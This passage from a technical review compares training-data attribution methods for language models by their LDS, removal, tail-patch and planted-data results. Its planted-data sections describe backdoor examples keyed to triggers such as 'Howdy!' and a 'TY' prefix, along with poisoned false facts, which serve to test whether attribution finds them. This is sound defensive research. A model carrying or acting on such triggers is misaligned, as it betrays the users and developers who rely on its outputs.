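Li and colleagues used the same GPT-2 training setup. The table arranges their LDS results from earlier sections by how much the projection shrinks each matrix. The per-matrix numbers are calculated.

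| Reduction of each side | Numbers per 768 × 768 matrix | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 576 | 0.137 |
| 16-fold | 2,304 | 0.214 |
| 8-fold | 9,216 | 0.312 |
| 4-fold, with LoRIF's truncated curvature | 36,864 | 0.388 |
| none (EK-FAC) | 589,824 | 0.394 |

Each fourfold increase in stored numbers raises LoGra's LDS by 0.08 to 0.10, until it almost reaches EK-FAC's. Most of LoGra's shortfall on this model therefore seems to come from too small a projection. Representation similarity scored only 0.010.

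It is unclear what this implies for Llama-3-8B. LoGra stores 4,096 numbers per matrix, about as many as in the middle of this table, but it shrinks each side of the matrix at least 64-fold. Measuring the LDS would require training hundreds of 8-billion-parameter models.

Settings can also affect comparisons. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) reports a higher LDS for its own method, AirRep, than for LoGra, especially with larger subsets. But its LoGra runs covered only the feed-forward layers, used PCA initialisation and scaled all vectors to length one. PCA did worse than random matrices on GPT-2 in Choe and colleagues' tests and on Nautival's small transformer (0.593 against 0.633 before tuning the damping). TrackStar's results suggest that scaling to length one also lowers the LDS. AirRep may still be better than LoGra, but probably by less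 than the paper reports.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

Most users want to know whether the model would have behaved differently without certain examples, and removal tests come closest to measuring this. Li and colleagues chose ten queries and, for each one, removed the examples that LoGra ranked highest or lowest out of 232,585. They then retrained GPT2-small with three seeds per removal. The table shows the change in the query's *perplexity*, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the text.

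| Examples removed | Highest-ranked | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.90 | −0.06 |
| 2,325 (1%) | +2.77 | −0.60 |
| 23,258 (10%) | +7.63 | −2.50 |
| 58,146 (25%) | +12.71 | −4.14 |

Removing the 128 top-ranked examples, or 0.06% of the data, raises perplexity about a third as much as removing the top 1%, so LoGra puts many of the strongest influences near the top. Removing data also shortens training, which could raise perplexity on its own. But removing the lowest-ranked examples shortens training just as much and lowers perplexity, so the ranking must contain real information. LoRIF's figures were always within 0.4 of LoGra's. Removing the same number of examples at random would have helped show how much losing any data affects perplexity.

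Removing one example at a time is a much harder test because the effect is so small. Li and colleagues reduced the training set to 1,024 sequences and picked 50 at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all 1,024 sequences and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen sequences, for 2,550 training runs in total. Within a seed, all models had the same initial weights and saw the data in the same order, so the missing sequence was the only difference. They then averaged the change in loss over the seeds.

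The rank correlation between the scores and these measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra. Assuming roughly normal distributions, these correlations imply that, of two random training examples, the one with the higher score would be the more influential one about 64% of the time for LoRIF and 62% for LoGra, compared with 50% for guessing.

An ordinary user may get worse results than these. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over 50 trained models, while a user normally has one. In a set of only 1,024 sequences, each sequence also matters far more than it would among millions. But the measured effects probably still contain some noise after 50 seeds, and randomly chosen examples may be harder to rank than the few with strong effects.

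### Taking one more training step

The tail-patch score is the rise in the query output's probability after one more training step. It takes little enough compute to measure on a model with 70 billion parameters.

Chang and colleagues take a separate training step for each retrieved example and average the results. Li and colleagues instead train on all the retrieved examples as one batch, using 8 examples for OLMo-3-7B and 48 for Apertus-70B. They also tune the learning rate by hand. Scores from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

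On GPT2-small, gradient methods with a higher LDS also had higher tail-patch scores. Representation similarity fit this pattern least. The agreement is encouraging for using tail-patch scores on models too large to retrain, though it comes from one small model.

A tail-patch score measures what the model would learn from an example now. The model may learn nothing more from an example it has already learned thoroughly, even if it would not have produced the output without that example. The test also measures almost exactly what a gradient dot product predicts, so it favours gradient methods over text search.

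### Relevant examples are not always influential

Chang and colleagues found that the usual way of judging attribution results, reading the top examples to see whether they look related to the query, can be misleading for facts. BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages did more to raise the probability of the right answer. Their results overlapped more for larger models and for models trained on more text.

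Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch on OLMo-3-7B when they compared the relevance ratings described earlier with tail-patch scores. The language model that produced the ratings was not given the influence scores.

| Method | Relevance | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 2.83 | 0.144% |
| LoGra | 2.49 | 0.546% |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.986% |

Someone who only read the results would prefer representation similarity to LoGra, although LoGra's examples raise the probability of the output almost four times as much.

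The rater judged 32% of LoGra's top results on OLMo-3-7B completely irrelevant, and 41% on Apertus-70B. For LoRIF with a larger projection, the figures were 18% and 16%, and its tail-patch scores were also higher. Many of LoGra's irrelevant results are therefore probably noise from compression, rather than training examples that influenced the model in ways the rater couldn't see.

Choe and colleagues also retrieved examples unrelated to the query, mostly with Pythia-1.4B, and offer three explanations. The model's output may be so incoherent that its gradient means little. The billion tokens they searched may contain nothing similar to the query. Or the examples may really be influential, through features that people can hardly perceive.

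A user can check each explanation. If incoherent output is the cause, a coherent answer from the same model should give better results. To test for missing data, the user can add a closely related document to the training set, train on it briefly, rebuild the store and check whether the document ranks near the top. The imperceptible-features explanation needs the most caution because it could be used to excuse any bad result. It gains support if a tail-patch test finds that the odd examples raise the probability of the output more than random ones do.

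Li and colleagues describe an influence that text search would miss. LoRIF and LoGra both ranked the same training example first for many sensitive queries, including one about the psychological effects of verbal abuse and one about a negligence case. In the training example, a user asks for a discriminatory monologue set in a fictional future, and the assistant adds a disclaimer and then complies. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learned this pattern. That's plausible, but the example could also rank first for so many different queries because it is an outlier with a large gradient. Removing it and retraining the model would settle the question.

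### Finding planted examples

In a planted-data test, researchers add examples with an unusual feature to the training data, train the model until it shows the feature, and check whether the method finds the added examples. They know the right answers in advance, so they need only one training run.

Lin and colleagues tested RapidIn with planted data. The training file in huawei-lin's repository combines the 52,000 instructions of the Alpaca data set with 5,000 backdoor examples marked by the word "Howdy!". They compared RapidIn with random selection, embedding similarity, BM25, influence functions and TracIn.

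Two later studies reran the test. In the one by Pan and colleagues, reported earlier, RapidIn found roughly 60% of the planted examples, while random selection would have found about 9% (calculated). *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shares an author with the RapidIn paper. It used 438 planted examples among 5,000 and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is 1 if all the planted examples rank above all the others, and close to the planted share, here 0.09, if the order is random.

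On Pythia-6.9B, RapidIn scored about 0.85 after the model had trained on the data, but only 0.10 on the pretrained model before this training (calculated from the reported average and gap). Ran and colleagues treat the low score as a weakness because they also want to predict which data will be useful before training. For tracing an output to its causes, the gap is useful because it indicates that RapidIn's scores depend on what the model has learned. A text-embedding search returns the same list for both models. Pan and colleagues got much better results on models that had not trained on the data, perhaps because they averaged the scores over many queries.

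Even so, success with "Howdy!" is weaker evidence than success in a retraining test, because the planted examples and the queries share a visible word. Searching the file for that word would find every planted example without gradients. In Nautival's backdoor test, comparing hidden states beat every gradient method, since an obvious trigger strongly affects the hidden states. Ordinary keyword search does worse than searching for the trigger alone, because it also matches the many other words in a query. When Ran and colleagues mixed 100,000 web pages into the data, only 7% of BM25's top ten results contained the trigger.

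A test with planted data can also penalise correct scores. If 5,000 examples all teach the same greeting, each should get an influence score near zero, like the duplicates in the first section, but a method does better on the test if it ranks them highly.

Nautival also tried to find wrongly labelled examples by their self-influence. Without curvature, self-influence is the squared length of the gradient, so it ranked the examples exactly as gradient length did. Adding curvature made the result slightly worse.

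### RapidIn and LoGra side by side

No published study seems to have compared RapidIn and LoGra by retraining, but two have compared them on planted data. In Pan and colleagues' "Howdy!" test, LoGra found somewhat more planted examples than RapidIn on the one model where both ran. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared them more broadly in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* to promote their own method, RepT, which compares hidden states and their gradients.

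The planted-data tests used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA. The planted data were harmful answers, examples in which the prefix "TY" reversed the sentiment of the answer, and false facts that replaced silver's symbol with sodium's or Canada with Korea. The table shows the range of areas under the precision-recall curve. TracIn here means dot products of gradients, with each layer's gradient scaled to length one.

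| Planted data | Share planted | RapidIn | LoGra | TracIn | RepT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 0.04–0.06 | 0.05–0.21 | 0.33–0.59 | 1.00 |
| "TY" backdoor | 5% | 0.05 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.05–0.08 | 1.00 |
| False facts about silver | 10% | 0.15–0.19 | 0.59–0.72 | 0.34–0.47 | 0.99–1.00 |
| False facts about Canada | 10% | 0.12–0.19 | 0.40–0.75 | 0.45–0.62 | 0.93–0.96 |

RapidIn does little better than chance, but there is reason to doubt this result. RapidIn compresses the same layer-normalised gradients that the TracIn column uses, so its scores should be noisy versions of TracIn's. These adapters are small, and compressing their gradients to 65,536 numbers should not lower the result from 0.59 to 0.06. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the shuffle destroys information about position, but applying one fixed shuffle to every vector leaves all dot products unchanged. If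 shuffling ruined the scores, the program probably shuffled the queries and the training examples differently.

The figures for LoGra may also be unreliable. Li, Zhao and colleagues exclude it from their running-time comparison, saying it requires retraining the model. LoGra works on a finished checkpoint, so they may have set it up differently from Choe and colleagues. The failure on the "TY" backdoor is more convincing because it affected all the gradient methods. The poisoned examples closely resemble clean ones apart from the prefix and the changed sentiment, so gradients of the whole answer may mostly reflect what the two have in common.

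These studies suggest that LoGra is somewhat better than RapidIn at finding planted data, but they do not show how well either method would do with a store the size of the other's.

### Are influence functions too fragile to trust?

Several papers have concluded that influence functions do not work in deep networks. The best known is *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020). Li, Zhao and colleagues cite it and other papers as evidence that the scores are numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. Ran and colleagues point to a study of small networks in which every approximation of the Hessian got worse as the network got deeper. If that trend continues, models with dozens of layers should be among the worst cases.

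One reply is that many tests of single removals were too noisy to show anything. Li and colleagues averaged over 50 seeds to reduce the noise and found correlations clearly above zero, with a 95% interval of 0.353 to 0.377 for LoGra.

Defenders also point out, correctly, that the damped formula estimates a local response of the trained model, as explained in the first section, so retraining from scratch is the wrong test for it. But this narrower interpretation doesn't make the scores more accurate, and it doesn't help someone who wants to know what retraining would do.

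Ran and colleagues instead leave out the Hessian, as RapidIn does. This avoids the instability, but the earlier comparison of LoGra with plain dot products on GPT2-small showed that an imperfect curvature estimate can be much better than none.

I think the removal tests are the fairest basis for judging the objection. They show that the scores can identify groups of examples that matter, but rank individual examples only moderately better than guessing. A developer can reasonably use the scores to choose which hundred documents to inspect or remove. The scores are too weak to prove that a particular document caused an output, or to decide how much its author should be paid.

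### A procedure to run on a small model first

GPT2-small and about 1,000 training texts are enough for a first check. Training the model on these texts for three epochs should take less than a minute on a data-centre GPU (calculated).

1. **Use 20 training examples as queries.** With normalised scores, each should rank first for itself. If not, look for mismatched projections or settings.
2. **Compare compressed scores with exact ones.** Compute a few hundred scores from full gradients with the same layers and normalisation. If the rankings differ a lot, store more numbers per example.
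3. **Look for repeated results.** If the same examples appear in the top ten for unrelated queries, check the lengths of their gradients.
4. **Plant about 50 false statements in varied wording,** train on them and ask about them in different words. Run a text-embedding search as well, and compute the scores again on the model from before this training. A useful method should beat the text search and do worse on the earlier model.
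5. **Run a tail-patch test** on the top ten examples, ten random ones and ten from keyword search. The top ten should raise the probability of the output the most.
6. **Remove the top 5% for each of ten queries** and retrain with three seeds. Compare the loss with that of models trained after three random removals of the same size, also with three seeds each. This takes 39 training runs.

If random examples do as well as the top-ranked ones in the last two tests, the scores are not usable with these settings. Good results on a small model do not guarantee good results on a large one, where compression is usually heavier. The self-match check, the search for repeated results and the tail-patch test are therefore worth repeating on the full-size model, since none requires retraining.
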